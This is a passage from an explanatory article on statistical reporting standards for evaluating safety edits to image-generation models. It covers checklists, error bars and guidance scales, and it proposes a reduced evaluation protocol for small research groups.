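NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with each paper. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and give a short reason. To answer "yes" on statistical significance, they need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also say which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

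Other questions cover how the authors chose their settings and how much computing each experiment took. Under the guidance, authors should also say whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. An honest answer can alert reviewers to versions that the paper leaves out.

The NeurIPS checklist requires authors to say whether they report error bars, but they can answer "no". Ahn and Jung did, and NeurIPS published their paper. Error bars for every method they compared would have taken a lot of compute, but five more runs of their main version would have added only about a sixth to the 29 runs they reported.

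The REFORMS checklist is for scientific studies that use machine learning. It has 32 items in eight groups, including one group on data leakage and one on metrics and uncertainty. Papers on concept erasure are outside its intended scope, but the leakage questions would suit them well.

Neither checklist covers guidance scales. Two 2026 proposals from researchers do, though they are not conference rules. Dufour and colleagues recommend that researchers tune the scale for each model and report error bars over several training seeds. *Guidance Matters* recommends comparing methods at matched effective scales.

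Evidence on what authors do is limited, and the best for this field is Yousaf and colleagues' list of 12 safety methods. Nine of the original papers measured quality on COCO, and seven of those used no other prompts and no human study. Eleven papers reported FID and eleven reported CLIP score. The list doesn't cover error bars, seeds or image counts, so it is a better guide to common practice than to whether papers follow any checklist.

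### A minimum for small groups

Small groups may lack the computing power for the full procedure, which needs about 29 sets, or 290,000 pictures. At two seconds each, generating them would take almost a week on one chip. The procedure also requires training 13 extra edits, which would take about 20 minutes for DES but would be infeasible for a method that retrains a model from scratch.

A smaller version would still catch most of the likely errors:

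1. Generate one set from each model with the same captions and starting noise, and score both with the same code.
2. Report a bootstrap interval for the difference, along with a distance based on DINOv2 features.
3. Run the base model at two lower guidance scales.
4. Repeat the edit twice with new training seeds, each time comparing it with a fresh set from the base model.
5. Collect 300 blind votes on random pairs, with separate questions about realism and prompt-following.

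This takes eight sets, or about 44 hours on one chip. Its main weakness is the small number of training runs. With three edits, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so a standard deviation of 0.145 would give a margin of about ±0.36 points. That is precise enough to confirm a gain of one point, but not one of 0.3.

The minimum checks leave out the placebo, so a group that runs only these checks can say that the edited model scored better but not that the safety training was responsible. Groups that can't run even the minimum checks should claim only that they saw no large loss of quality, and report the smallest loss their test could detect.

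They can also publish the pictures from both models, as Stein and colleagues did for all 41 of their generators. Other researchers could then rescore the pictures, try other metrics and run blind comparisons without generating anything new.
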